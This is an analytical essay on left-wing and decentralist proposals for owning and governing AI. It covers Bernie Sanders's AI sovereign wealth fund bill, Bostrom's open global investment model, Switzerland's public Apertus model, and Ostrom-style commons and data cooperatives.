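As a left-wing transhumanist, the sociologist James Hughes has a different objection to the TESCREAL label. *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*, which he wrote with the researcher Eli Sennesh, argues that Gebru and Torres described a loose set of philosophies as if it were a plot by Silicon Valley's elite, and that the left needs its own vision of the future. Calling their critique a conspiracy theory is too strong, since Bostrom and Yudkowsky do fit most of the labels. But Hughes is a counterexample to any claim that transhumanism belongs to billionaires. He and Sennesh later discussed the limits of "bourgeois futurism" with the left-wing podcast Bungacast (2025).

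Hughes set out his position, which he calls democratic transhumanism, in *Citizen Cyborg* (2004). He agrees with the Extropians that people should control their own bodies and minds. But he argues that if only the rich can afford longer lives or better memories, the technology will deepen inequality, and that few people in an unequal society are free to choose it. He therefore wants governments to check that enhancements are safe and make them available to everyone, for example through public health care. This tradition also has roots in the 1920s, when the biologist J. B. S. Haldane and the physicist J. D. Bernal, both Marxists for much of their lives, imagined people remaking their bodies.

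Applied to AI, this reasoning implies that access should be universal and regulation public. The weights need not be free for anyone to copy, because a public service could give everyone the benefits. Decentralists will object that a state supplying everyone's enhancements can also withhold them. Hughes relies on democracy to prevent that, but democracy may weaken if, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, AI makes citizens less necessary to the state.

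### Decentralists and the left compared

Hughes shows that one can share the transhumanists' hopes but reject the libertarians' economics. The table compares the two camps' usual positions, though each camp has exceptions.

| | Decentralists | Left critics |
|---|---|---|
| Private property | People should own their machines, keys and copies of models | Companies shouldn't own what they built from common knowledge and other people's labour |
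| Markets | Competition and payments let strangers cooperate without a boss | Competition has produced a few giants, and workers bargain with them from weakness |
| The state | A dangerous central authority that needs strict limits | The public's main means of controlling companies, though companies often capture it |
| Labour | Independent contributors, whom a network pays for results | Employees, who need secure pay, unions and a say in how AI affects their work |
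| Growth | Mostly good, if defensive technology keeps up | Disputed: some want to share abundance, others want to use less energy and material |
| Building AGI | Mostly yes, if many people control it | Disputed: some want the public to own it, others reject the goal |

Despite these differences, the two camps often want the same thing. Both would oppose merging the leading laboratories into one project close to the US government. Decentralists fear a single protector, while the AI Now Institute sees the government as the industry's "chief enabler" and would expect the companies to gain even more influence over it. Both camps want developers to disclose their training data, decentralists so that they can rebuild the model and left critics so that they can see whose work went into it. Both also have reason to like models that run on a person's own computer, because advertising companies and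 employers can't easily monitor their use.

People with opposite beliefs about AI sometimes make the same demand. According to Brennan, Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. Yudkowsky also wants to stop the most advanced work, although Torres has criticised him for being willing to risk nuclear war to enforce a ban. Brennan replies that any moratorium would need some threat of force behind it.

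The camps tend to disagree once they turn to remedies. Open developers want to train on whatever they can find, including the outputs of closed models. Zuckerberg asked the US government to loosen its rules on training data so that American open models could compete with Chinese ones. An illustrator whose pictures are in the data would see that as the original wrong on a larger scale. Requiring consent and payment would protect the illustrator, but it could leave only rich companies able to train a model.

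Decentralised networks cause a similar conflict over labour. Bittensor pays contributors according to scores, without checking their identity. A decentralist sees this as an open market that nobody can be shut out of, but a union organiser may see it as piecework with no minimum wage, done by workers who don't know one another and have no employer to bargain with.

The left and the decentralists disagree most sharply over public power. Some decentralised projects hope to make large training runs impossible to regulate, which would leave a left government unable to limit or tax the industry. Decentralists, in turn, are alarmed by public ownership because the body that commands the police would also control the models. The left can answer that voters can at least remove a government, whereas few people have any power to remove Mark Zuckerberg from Meta. That answer is persuasive as long as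 elections work, but theorists of AI-enabled coups worry about what happens if elections fail.

### Take over AI, or shrink it?

The left is also divided about whether AI is worth controlling. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* accuses much of the intellectual left of dismissing AI as fake. It quotes the writer Cory Doctorow, who calls AI "just a word guessing program", and the linguist Emily Bender, who argues that a system trained only on the form of language can't in principle learn its meaning. No improvement in AI could count against Bender's claim, so it is a philosophical position about meaning rather than a prediction about what AI can do. Predictions have fared badly, such as the magazine *N+1*'s claim in autumn 2025 that progress was slowing and would stall, which came weeks before three much stronger models appeared.

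Transformer also calls it contradictory to say that bosses are replacing workers with AI and that AI can't do the work. But both can be true. Companies replaced telephone staff with recorded menus that most callers hated, because the menus were cheaper. Bender and Alex Hanna argue in *The AI Con* (2025) that AI will make people's jobs worse rather than take them. Their claim is coherent, but it becomes less plausible as AI gets better at the work.

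People can refuse AI without believing it is useless. In *Blood in the Machine* (2023), Brian Merchant describes the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s. The machines worked well enough, but the workers objected that factory owners were using them to cut wages and employ children. Gebru takes a more moderate position and would replace all-purpose models with small ones that serve a definite need. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, built speech recognition for its own language from recordings its community had agreed to share.

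Others on the left want to take the technology over. In *Fully Automated Luxury Communism* (2019), the British journalist Aaron Bastani argues that automation could end scarcity if the public owned it, and he has called for a working week of 10 to 12 hours. Leigh Phillips and Michal Rozworski argue in *The People's Republic of Walmart* (2019) that a democratic society could plan its economy, since huge companies already plan their internal economies by computer. Bernie Sanders, who takes AI's dangers seriously, would give the public shares in AI companies. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI who is not on the left, told Transformer that people who want an active state should be the first to use AI to improve public services.

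These strategies can undermine one another. A public that lives partly on AI profits has a reason to want the industry to grow, which makes the industry harder to shrink. But if the left refuses to use AI, it will have little influence over how everyone else uses it.

Collective bargaining lets workers limit how companies use AI without owning the technology or proving that it is a con. In 2023 Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike for 148 days, partly over AI. The resulting contract lets writers use AI if the studio agrees, but bars studios from requiring them to use it or from treating its output as a writer's work. The writers had leverage because the studios depended on them, and the studios will depend on them less as AI gets better at writing scripts.

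## Public shareholding in AI companies

Workers can bargain over AI only while their employer needs them, whereas shareholders keep their claim on profits, and usually their votes, even if the company doesn't need them. Several proposals would therefore make the public a shareholder in AI companies. The most ambitious one in US politics comes from Senator Bernie Sanders, who wants the public to own half of every large AI company.

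### The argument from collective knowledge

Sanders made his case in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, an essay published in The New York Times on 1 June 2026. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. AI models get their value from the books, songs, code, research and conversations that people have produced over generations.
2. Companies used most of this material without permission or payment.
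3. When a public resource generates wealth, the public should share in that wealth.
4. So the public should own part of the companies, with both an income and a vote.

Sanders complains that the companies stole the material and also that they used a public resource, but these complaints don't fit together very well. If the material was stolen, it belonged to particular writers and artists, who should get the compensation, whereas anyone was free to use a public resource, and the companies would owe something more like rent. His fund follows the second idea, since someone who never published anything would receive the same payment as a novelist.

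Using a common resource doesn't normally make the public a part-owner of the result. Novelists learn from earlier novels and drug companies rely on published science, but few people conclude that the public owns half of each novel or drug. Sanders could reply that the public does have a claim on all such income. The economist Herbert Simon argued in 2000 that social capital, including shared knowledge, accounts for about 90% of income in rich countries. But this argument supports high taxes on large incomes in general and gives no special reason to take shares in AI companies.

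AI differs from these cases partly because developers copy much of what people have written, and the resulting models compete with the people who wrote it. That is a good reason to compensate a writer who loses work, but it is less clear why it entitles everyone else to a share.

Sanders also compares human knowledge to the oil that pays for public funds in Norway and Alaska. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that those governments already owned or controlled their oil, as Leddy reports in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*. Oil also runs out, whereas a book is still available to everyone else after a company trains a model on it.

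The argument also doesn't establish how large the public's share should be. A language model would be worth almost nothing without the text it learned from, but the same is true of the chips and the engineering, so setting the share at half is a political choice.

Elsewhere in the essay, Sanders points out that AI will profoundly affect everyone's life, which is a better basis for giving the public a say. People can deserve some influence over decisions about AI even if they contributed nothing to the technology. However, legislation can also give them that influence, so this doesn't show that the public needs shares.

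### Why only Americans would be paid

Sanders writes that the wealth from AI "must benefit humanity", but his fund would pay only Americans. They make up about 4.2% of the world's population and would be entitled to the same share of the fund's payments if everyone who shares in human knowledge had an equal claim. The Kenyan workers who labelled data for OpenAI would get nothing, although they contributed more directly than most Americans did.

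One defence is that the United States can tax only companies within its reach, and other countries are free to tax theirs. This explains why the US government would collect the money, but not why it should keep all of it. Most of the leading companies are American, so most other countries have little to tax. A government may reasonably put its own citizens first, as it does with other revenue, but then the argument rests on national taxing power rather than on humanity's common knowledge. To be consistent, Sanders could send part of the income abroad or let other governments hold some of the shares.

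### What the bill would do

Sanders introduced the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act on 18 June. A sovereign wealth fund is a government-owned pool of investments. An essay for the LPE Project, a forum on law and political economy, describes the bill as applying the essayists' own plan for having AI companies pay tax in shares.

The companies would have to create the shares. *An End to AI Competition*, by the American Action Forum, a think tank that opposes the bill, gives the example of a company with 100 shares. The company would issue 100 more to the Treasury, so the existing owners would keep their shares but own half as much of the company. This would apply to every class of share, so a founder who held 80% of the votes through special shares would be left with 40%.

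The bill would cover any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from certain AI businesses. These include data centres, AI chips and related equipment, advanced robotics, and models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. A company with other businesses would have to separate them from its AI work within 90 days, which would be very hard for a company like Google, whose AI is built into its other products. The collective-knowledge argument also applies less clearly to some of these businesses, since a chipmaker profits from AI but doesn't need other people's creative work to make chips.

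Under the levy, which Sanders calls a one-time tax, a company that later issued shares to investors or staff would have to give the fund an equal number. If a company sold $10 billion of new shares at a fair price to pay for an expansion, the fund's stake would grow by about $5 billion at the expense of the existing private owners. Those owners would gain only if the expansion were worth more than twice what it cost. Companies could avoid this by borrowing or reinvesting profits, but a young laboratory that depends on investors would find it much harder to grow.

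A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would run the fund. The president would nominate the members from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House, and the Senate would confirm them. No more than four could belong to one party. One seat would be for labour, and others would require experience in areas such as privacy, AI or managing public funds. Members would serve five years, and the president could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

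The commission would vote the shares and choose representatives for the companies' boards. It would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. Its representatives could pursue these goals even when doing so cost the company money, and other shareholders couldn't sue them for it.

In the essay, Sanders promised the public equal representation on each board. The bill might give the public more, because the commission must elect as many directors as its shares allow. Some shareholders never vote, and if a fifth of the other votes went unused, the fund would cast about 56% of the total, enough to elect every director under the usual American rules.

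Roll Call (2026) judged that the bill was unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. BillTrack50 (2026) lists a single sponsor and no action since the Senate referred it to the Finance Committee on the day Sanders introduced it. It will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless it passes first. But in a June survey, about seven in ten Americans said the government should require AI companies to transfer half of their stock to such a fund, according to Schena (2026).

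### Where $1,000 a person would come from

*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, a press release from the senator's office, says that a 5% annual dividend could pay everyone in the country more than $1,000. The arithmetic is right. Five per cent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of roughly 340 million people. But the result depends heavily on what the fund owns and what happens to share prices:

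| Case | Value of the fund | 5% of that value | Payment per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders's estimate | $7 trillion | $350 billion | About $1,030 |
| Share prices fall by half | $3.5 trillion | $175 billion | About $515 |
| The fund owns only half of Anthropic, valued at $965 billion | $0.48 trillion | $24 billion | About $71 |
| Sanders's estimate, shared among all of humanity | $7 trillion | $350 billion | About $43 |

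A $7 trillion fund implies that the companies are worth about $14 trillion in total. Since Anthropic, one of the most valuable laboratories, is worth less than a tenth of that, much of the money must come from larger companies that supply chips and data centres.

The cash is also uncertain. The fund would receive half of any dividends the companies paid, so it would collect $350 billion a year only if they paid $700 billion in total. Technology companies generally pay small dividends, and the leading laboratories are still struggling to make a profit. Under the bill, payments must not require the fund to sell shares. Congress would also have to approve the spending and could use it for housing or health care instead of direct payments.

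Sanders told the Associated Press that taxpayers wouldn't lose any money even if the AI bubble burst. That is true in that the government would have paid nothing for the shares, but people who had come to rely on the payments would lose income. According to the bill's findings, Alaska's annual payment from its oil fund fell from $3,284 a person in 2022 to $1,312 in 2023.

### An owner with an interest in growth

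In *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, the data scientist Nathan Sanders and the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) share the bill's goals but fear that it would make the government protect AI companies. They argue that if Nvidia grew from $5 trillion to $10 trillion, the value of the public's stake would double, so the fund's managers would be as eager as any private investor for Nvidia to sell chips. They point to Norway, whose fund owns large stakes in oil companies but doesn't seem to have made them greener. In their view, Norway's dependence on those companies has held back its climate policy.

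The bill partly addresses this concern. American public pension funds must usually put financial returns first, while the commission would have several other goals. But voters could still pressure politicians to protect the fund's value. If a safety law cut AI share prices by 10%, the fund would lose $700 billion and the annual payment would fall by about $100 a person.

Nathan Sanders and Schneier would rather tax the industry, for example on its data centres' energy use, and create a public AI option. But a tax wouldn't remove the government's conflict of interest. Norway also taxes oil profits at 78%, and a government that relies on such revenue has a reason to keep the industry going even if it owns no shares. Owning shares probably makes the conflict worse, because share prices fall as soon as investors expect stricter rules, while revenue from an energy tax falls only when companies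 use less energy.

DeHaven adds that the federal government buys from AI companies, investigates them and can prosecute them, and couldn't do so neutrally if it owned half of them. The American Action Forum also worries about competition. US law generally bars one person from serving as a director of two competing companies, but the fund would have representatives pursuing the same goals at all the competing AI companies.

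### Another form of concentration

David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI czar, said he could almost support Sanders' proposal as a "stupidity tax" on AI executives who had frightened the public with predictions of mass unemployment. But he opposed it because he thought public ownership would speed up "corporate-government fusion" (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*). He warned that a central government AI could rewrite history, watch citizens and make benefits depend on approved behaviour.

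In June 2026 Goertzel likewise replied to Sanders that state ownership is another form of concentration. He is right about votes, because the leading laboratories now have largely separate owners, but under the bill one commission would hold half the votes at all of them and at their main suppliers. The commission would also be less independent than it looks, because a party that held the presidency and both houses of Congress would control the lists, the nominations and the confirmations. The Supreme Court has weakened limits on the president's power to dismiss officials in recent years, so the commissioners' protection from dismissal might not last.

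The fund would, however, spread income among 340 million people. Decentralised networks, Goertzel's own alternative, have so far done badly at this, because a few large holders usually own most of the tokens.

Sacks's warning also applies to the present arrangement, since the government had no shares in Anthropic when it barred foreigners from the company's models. Board votes would add to the power the government already has and could make its use harder to see, because a company might comply with a director's request without any public order. The bill would help by requiring the commission to publish its votes every quarter, but the commission would not have to publish everything a director says in a meeting.

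### Half of the companies or all of them

Some socialists think the bill leaves too much in private hands. Blake (2026), in *Bernie Sanders’ AI “sovereign wealth fund”*, calls it a public-private partnership to bail out the technology giants. The bill forbids the fund from rescuing failing AI companies, but a government that depended on their share prices could still help them in other ways.

In *Bernie Sanders' meeting with tech CEO sparks discussion on public ownership*, Cooper wants full public ownership under workers' control. Cooper argues that a fund would tie social services to AI share prices, so the public would have to support the industry's growth or see its services collapse. This resembles the objection from Nathan Sanders and Schneier, but Cooper draws the opposite conclusion. Full ownership would remove the private shareholders who demand growth, and the government could run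 the companies without a profit. But it would also remove the only other owners who could resist the government, and public services would still be at risk if they relied on AI revenue.

The socialist magazine Jacobin defends the bill and would like to go further. *The Criticisms of Bernie's AI Wealth Fund Idea Don't Hold Up* gives three reasons for the policy: it would compensate people for the work that went into the models, give the government votes to steer the companies, and raise money for the public. The last two can hold even if the first, which rests on the argument from collective knowledge, fails. *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) adds that executives who predict that their products will destroy people's livelihoods can hardly call partial nationalisation unfair. This works well against those executives, but the case for public ownership shouldn't depend on what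 they say, and Sacks noted that Altman and Amodei had begun to retract their predictions.

*How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (Wilkins and Tucker, 2026) argues that critics overlook the "civic dividends" of government stakes in companies. These benefits seem more likely if citizens can influence how the commission votes, but under the bill they could do so only through the politicians who choose the commission's members.

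### What the companies have offered

AI companies have proposed public funds too. In April 2026 OpenAI suggested a "public wealth fund" that would give every citizen a stake in growth driven by AI. Anthropic has proposed national funds with stakes in AI, partly to "shape the sector's behavior". Elon Musk favours a "universal high income" paid by the federal government.

Sanders cites all three as support, but they don't amount to agreement with his plan. Ma relays a report that Altman first pitched public stakes to President Trump in early 2025, and that the talks concerned shares companies would hand over voluntarily. According to Cooper, Altman rejected a 50% stake when he met Sanders in June. Sanders told the Associated Press that a company that gave back 5% of its profits would be buying off the public, whereas he wants the public to have real power over decisions.

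Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that in return for a public stake, Anthropic and OpenAI may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty in making a profit. If so, a small stake without votes could be worse than none, because it would give the government a reason to protect the companies but no extra power to direct them.

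### Open global investment

Bostrom would spread ownership through the stock market. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) proposes that one or more companies develop AGI under government regulation, with shares that people, funds and governments worldwide can buy. Even rival governments could invest, perhaps with a limit of 20% per country.

AI companies could partly separate shareholders' income from their voting power. In Bostrom's illustration, all shares earn the same profits, but an A share has one vote, a B share ten and a C share 1,000. Anyone could buy A shares. B and C shares might be open only to citizens of countries that had agreed to rules for responsible AI, with some C shares going to founders.

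Investors would need to trust that the host government wouldn't seize the company once it became enormously valuable. The government would promise not to nationalise it, impose punitive taxes on it or force foreigners to sell their shares. The company could also place data centres in several countries, whose governments could take them over if the host broke its promises. Bostrom hopes that a rival power with a stake in the leading company would feel less need to race against it, though he accepts that this wouldn't make China give up its own projects today.

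He argues that this would be fairer to the world than nationalisation by the United States, which would exclude 95.8% of humanity even if every American had an equal stake. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0 (everybody has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). He puts US nationalisation at about 0.96 and worldwide share ownership at about 0.90 to 0.92.

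Bostrom's model would include more countries than giving Americans equal stakes, but it would probably concentrate ownership more among people who are already rich. If Americans had equal stakes, no 1% of the world's population could own more than about 24% of the total. The richest 1% would probably own about half of an open AGI company, because they already own almost half of the world's wealth and shares are more concentrated than other wealth.

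People without savings can't buy shares. Bostrom suggests that governments and charities could buy them on behalf of the poor, and that taxes on the profits would spread some of the benefit. But share prices already reflect investors' expectations that AI companies will do very well. A poor country that bought shares now would be paying the present owners for those expected profits, and would gain only if the companies did even better than expected. Under the Sanders bill, the public would instead get its shares for free.

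The bill is also the sort of levy Bostrom wants governments to rule out. It would halve the stakes of foreign investors, including Norway's fund, which owns shares in many American technology companies and which Sanders cites as a model. American pension funds would lose half their stakes too, though their members would receive the new payments. The two proposals differ most over whether existing property rights should survive the arrival of AGI. Bostrom relies on those rights because courts and investors already know how to enforce them, while Sanders thinks the companies' owners have taken too much that wasn't theirs.

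### Owning AI companies and banning superintelligence

In September Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. Sanders had wanted to slow AI down even before June, when he proposed the fund that would give the public half of the industry. In March he had introduced the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act (2026), which would halt the construction of new data centres until Congress passed safeguards. When he introduced the fund, he said the public must be able to slow AI down. The fund and the ban are compatible because he thinks the public should decide what AI companies do, including which products they may not build.

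An early summary of the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* counted AI that merely matched people across a broad range of tasks as superintelligence. The version that Sanders and Casar introduced covers AI that exceeds people across most domains or could destroy or disempower humanity, according to the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had set safety rules. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. Sanders accepts that this would ultimately require cooperation with China, and compares that cooperation to Ronald Reagan's nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The newspaper considered the bill unlikely to pass Congress.

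The two bills are consistent in principle, but they would work against each other financially. Part of the $7 trillion surely reflects investors' hopes for far more powerful AI, and a credible ban would lower that figure. If Congress created the fund first, millions of people would have a financial reason to oppose the ban. Passing the ban first and accepting a smaller fund would be safer.

The fund might also be less useful for slowing AI down than Sanders suggests. An owner with half of every laboratory could in theory tell them all to pause, which would solve much of the problem of laboratories racing each other. But the bill forbids the commission from using its votes in any way that coordinates competitors' conduct. That clause addresses the worry about monopoly, but it could also prevent a joint pause, so a slowdown would probably need a separate law.

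Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the ban would also outlaw any system with one of six "precursor" traits. One is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and the bill's sponsors say that current models can automate it. Another is hacking ability, and the bill bans possession as well as development, so it might apply to people who have downloaded an open-weight model like GLM-5.3.

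In November Casar proposed a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI. He thought some Republicans might support it. Such a narrow law could leave most current products on sale, and would then do less damage than a broader law to a public fund that depended on their profits.

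## Public models, commons and cooperatives

A government could build its own model instead of taking shares in AI companies. Nathan Sanders and Schneier hope this public option would set a "competitive baseline" that private models would have to match or beat to win customers, much as a public health insurer would for private insurers.

### How good a public model has to be

A public model benefits even people who never use it, as long as they could switch to it. Suppose a private assistant is worth $100 a month to a small business, and a public one is worth $60 and costs $10. The business can get $50 of benefit from the public model, so the company can charge it at most $50 for the private one. If the public model were worth only $15 and still cost $10, the company could charge up to $95. The option to switch also discourages other bad treatment. If the company starts training on its customers'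 documents, its product becomes less attractive, and customers will put up with that only until the public model becomes the better deal.

But a public model lowers prices only if it is a better deal than what people could already switch to. If a downloadable Chinese model is worth $80 to the same business and costs $10 to run, the private company can already charge only $30, and a public model worth $60 won't lower that price. The best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so a public model would have to be about as good as those open-weight models to push prices down further.

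A weaker public model can still be useful to customers who can't use Chinese models, or who need to know exactly what data went into a model. A hospital might keep one as a backup for essential jobs in case its supplier cut it off, as Anthropic had to do to its customers in June 2026. A public model can also show that developers can publish their data and respect authors' wishes, which makes it harder for companies to claim that nobody can.

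Sitaraman and Parek (2025), in *The Global Rise of Public AI*, use "public AI" more broadly, for any government effort to provide chips, data centres, models or applications. Some governments get these from private companies, through contracts or donations. Others fund networks of universities and research institutes, or, like China, work through companies they own or influence. A public option is a service that the government creates and runs itself. A government chatbot that runs on OpenAI's servers, by contrast, gives people no alternative if OpenAI is the problem. Sitaraman would also regulate the private companies like public utilities, according to a press release from the Economic Security Project.

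### Switzerland's Apertus

Nathan Sanders and Schneier's main example is Apertus, whose name is Latin for "open". Switzerland's two federal technical universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built it with the national supercomputing centre, CSCS. They released it in September 2025 in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) report in *Apertus* that the training data contained 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages, with about 40% of it not in English.

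The team set unusually strict rules for this data, using only openly available material and filtering out personal information and toxic text. It also excluded websites that had opted out of AI crawling as of January 2025, even from copies collected years earlier. To keep the model from memorising long passages, the training procedure skipped some tokens in each text. This mostly worked. The model couldn't reproduce ordinary books it had seen 128 times, but it could still reproduce some very famous texts, such as parts of the US Constitution. This happened because the web contains many slightly different copies of these texts, and the procedure skipped different tokens in each.

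The main training run took about 6 million GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour). At an illustrative rent of $2 to $3 per GPU-hour, that would cost $12 million to $18 million, excluding staff, experiments and failed runs. A leading private system costs hundreds of millions of dollars. EPFL's *Swiss AI Initiative* reports that the wider research programme began with more than 10 million GPU-hours and has 20 million Swiss francs in funding from the body that groups the federal universities. The run used about 13 times as much compute as Covenant-72B, the largest of the decentralised runs described earlier, but stayed under the compute threshold at which the European Union imposes extra safety duties.

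In July 2026 the team released Apertus 1.5, which continues the training of the original models. It adds images, audio, an optional reasoning mode and the ability to handle much longer documents. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) compares the 70-billion-weight version with other models before post-training. OLMo 3 comes from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, which also publishes its data, and Qwen3.5 is Alibaba's open-weight model. The figures are average scores in per cent.

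| Type of test | Apertus 1.0 (70 billion weights) | Apertus 1.5 (70 billion) | OLMo 3 (32 billion) | Qwen3.5 (27 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, mathematics and code | 42.6 | 58.3 | 67.5 | 82.8 |
| Factual knowledge | 44.4 | 47.3 | 51.5 | 67.7 |
| Multilingual | 52.7 | 52.3 | 46.4 | 53.6 |

Apertus has improved a lot at reasoning, mathematics and code, but Qwen3.5 is far ahead with well under half as many weights. Strict data rules probably explain some of the gap, but they can't explain all of it, since OLMo 3 is also fully open and does better on everything except languages. The finished Apertus 1.5 is also unreliable on facts. In one test of short factual questions, the larger model answered about 60% of them falsely, up from 54% for version 1.0.

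Its strength is in languages that companies neglect. Bilingual raters scored version 1.5's translations from German into Sursilvan, a variety of Romansh, at 77.1 out of 100, compared with 51.8 for version 1.0, according to persoenlich.com's *Lia Rumantscha*.

By September 2026, people had downloaded Apertus more than four million times, and the project team knew of at least 70 outside deployments, according to Swissinfo's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*. The canton of Ticino decided to use it to translate administrative documents, including the migration office's files on individuals, which officials don't want to send to a foreign company. A newsroom in Basel uses it to search years of parliamentary transcripts for politicians who have changed their positions, according to CSCS (2026). Liip, a Zurich agency, tested Apertus in a search tool for citizens' questions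 but has not used it for clients, mainly because the model's answers don't stick closely enough to the sources.

An engineer at Artificialy, a company that uses Apertus extensively, told Swissinfo that version 1.0 was already about two years behind the best American models when it came out. A model that far behind is unlikely to affect what OpenAI charges, and Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, said in the CSCS announcement that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies". Nathan Sanders and Schneier concede the gap in performance and praise the model mainly for its transparency, sustainability and respect for copyright. So far Apertus is an alternative to commercial models for particular jobs, such as Ticino's translations, and an example of good practice for other uses.

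The next version may narrow the gap. Apertus 2.0 is already in training and due in 2027, and Schlag says it will be the largest model the project's own machines can train, according to Blick's *Apertus 2.0*. The team also lacks the feedback from everyday use that big companies have in abundance. Since September, people who use Apertus through Lumo, an assistant from the Swiss company Proton, have been able to share anonymised chats with the researchers.

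### Public computing in the United States and beyond

Other public programmes lend researchers computing power and let them decide what to build. The US government began a pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource in January 2024. Sitaraman and Parek found that its resources were mostly donations from AI companies and other private bodies, including cloud computing from Amazon and model access from OpenAI and Anthropic. These donations help academics, but a company can stop donating, and researchers may hesitate to criticise a donor they rely on.

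In 2023 a US federal task force proposed spending $2.6 billion over six years on the National AI Research Resource, a small sum by the industry's standards. Microsoft alone planned to spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in its 2025 financial year, so the six-year budget would have covered about 12 days of that spending.

Empire AI, in New York State, depends less on AI companies. The state helps pay for a shared computing centre in Buffalo, which has plenty of hydropower, and scientists at partner universities guide the technical decisions. The project began with more than $400 million in public and private commitments. Sitaraman and Parek think such networks are good at training people and supporting research that nobody can sell, but would need far more money, for much longer, to rival private laboratories.

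Current AI is an international partnership founded at the Paris AI summit in 2025. It is trying to raise $2.5 billion over five years for a public alternative to private AI, according to EPFL's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI’s new chatbot*. Its first product, an experimental chatbot called Alpha Chat, took seven weeks to build from open-source parts and runs on Apertus. The chatbot doesn't present itself as a person or try to keep people talking, and users can delete all their data with one click. A company paid by advertisers might not make these choices, and they don't require the best model.

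### Ostrom's conditions

Researchers who share a publicly funded computer have the same problem as villagers who share a pasture. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Elinor Ostrom identified eight conditions that long-lasting commons tended to meet. Four of them apply most directly to AI:

- clear boundaries on who may use the resource and how much they may take
- rules that the users themselves help to make
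- monitoring by the users or by people who answer to them
- penalties that start small and grow with the offence

One of Ostrom's cases was Törbel, a village in the Swiss Alps. A rule from 1517 forbade villagers to send more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. The villagers voted on the rules. The official who imposed fines kept half of each one, which gave him a reason to look for offenders.

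Limits like these make sense because grass that one cow eats is gone. But when an office in Ticino downloads the weights of Apertus, everyone else can still download the same file, so there is no point in rationing copies. The problems with weights are paying for the next version and preventing harmful use. Compute is much more like the pasture, since two projects can't use the same chip at full power at the same time. Data, like weights, can be copied without being used up, but people may stop sharing it if they feel exploited, and nobody can make a leaked medical record private again.

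Here is how the four conditions apply to the Swiss project:

| Condition | Data | Weights | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries | Open sources, without the websites that opted out | Anyone who accepts the usage policy can download them, and the licence then lets copies circulate | Teams with a member at a Swiss institution, for a year or six months |
| Rules made by users | Website owners can withdraw their pages but have no vote | Developers write the charter that guides the model; users can alter their own copies | The research programme sets the terms, and academics compete for time |
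| Monitoring | Anyone can inspect the list of datasets | Nobody can watch what happens on private machines | The centre can count every GPU-hour |
| Graduated penalties | Little short of a lawsuit | Refusing further downloads, which hardly affects somebody who has a copy | The centre can warn a team, cut its time or suspend it |

The conditions suit compute best. Alps, the computer used to train Apertus, has 10,752 Nvidia chips, so it can supply at most about 94 million GPU-hours a year. Apertus 1.5 and related work received 9 million, nearly a tenth of that. Xu and colleagues report that another project needed the whole machine for about two weeks, during which Apertus could train only at night and on weekends. The programme holds two competitions a year for allocations of more than 500,000 GPU-hours. Apertus already takes a significant share of the public computing time, and its community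 lead told Swissinfo that people argue about this. Ostrom's work suggests that such a system will last longer if the researchers who lose out have had a say in the rules.

Publication makes the data fairly easy to monitor. In August 2026 the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group in Dublin, assessed how clear and complete the project's summary of its training data was (*Apertus v1.5*, 2026). Boundaries are harder to keep, because the team can leave a website out of the next training run if its owner objects, but it can't remove what models people have already downloaded learned from it.

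As with Chalmers's proposal for local control, the conditions hardly work for model weights. Nobody can monitor downloaded copies, so the important decisions have to be made before release.

### Data trusts and cooperatives

Some reformers would organise the people who supply data instead of building a public model. In a data trust, people hand the management of their data rights to trustees, who have a legal duty to act in their interest. Sylvie Delacroix and Neil Lawrence proposed in 2019 creating many such trusts, so that people could choose one whose policy they liked and switch if they changed their minds. In a data cooperative, the members own the organisation and usually elect the people who run it. Either could demand payment or set conditions before an AI company used the data.

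Several organisations already work roughly like this. UK Biobank, a charity, holds health data from 500,000 volunteers and decides which researchers may use it. Volunteers can withdraw but don't vote on its policies. MIDATA, a Swiss cooperative founded in 2015, lets people store their health data and choose which studies receive it. They can also join the cooperative as members and help govern it. Both organisations control access to data rather than a frontier model.

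READ-COOP comes closer to cooperative ownership of AI. Archives, universities and individuals set up this European cooperative in 2019 to run Transkribus, a service that reads handwritten historical documents. Members own the service and supply some of the material used to train it. The service can keep running without the budget of a frontier AI lab because its task is narrow and members need it for their own work.

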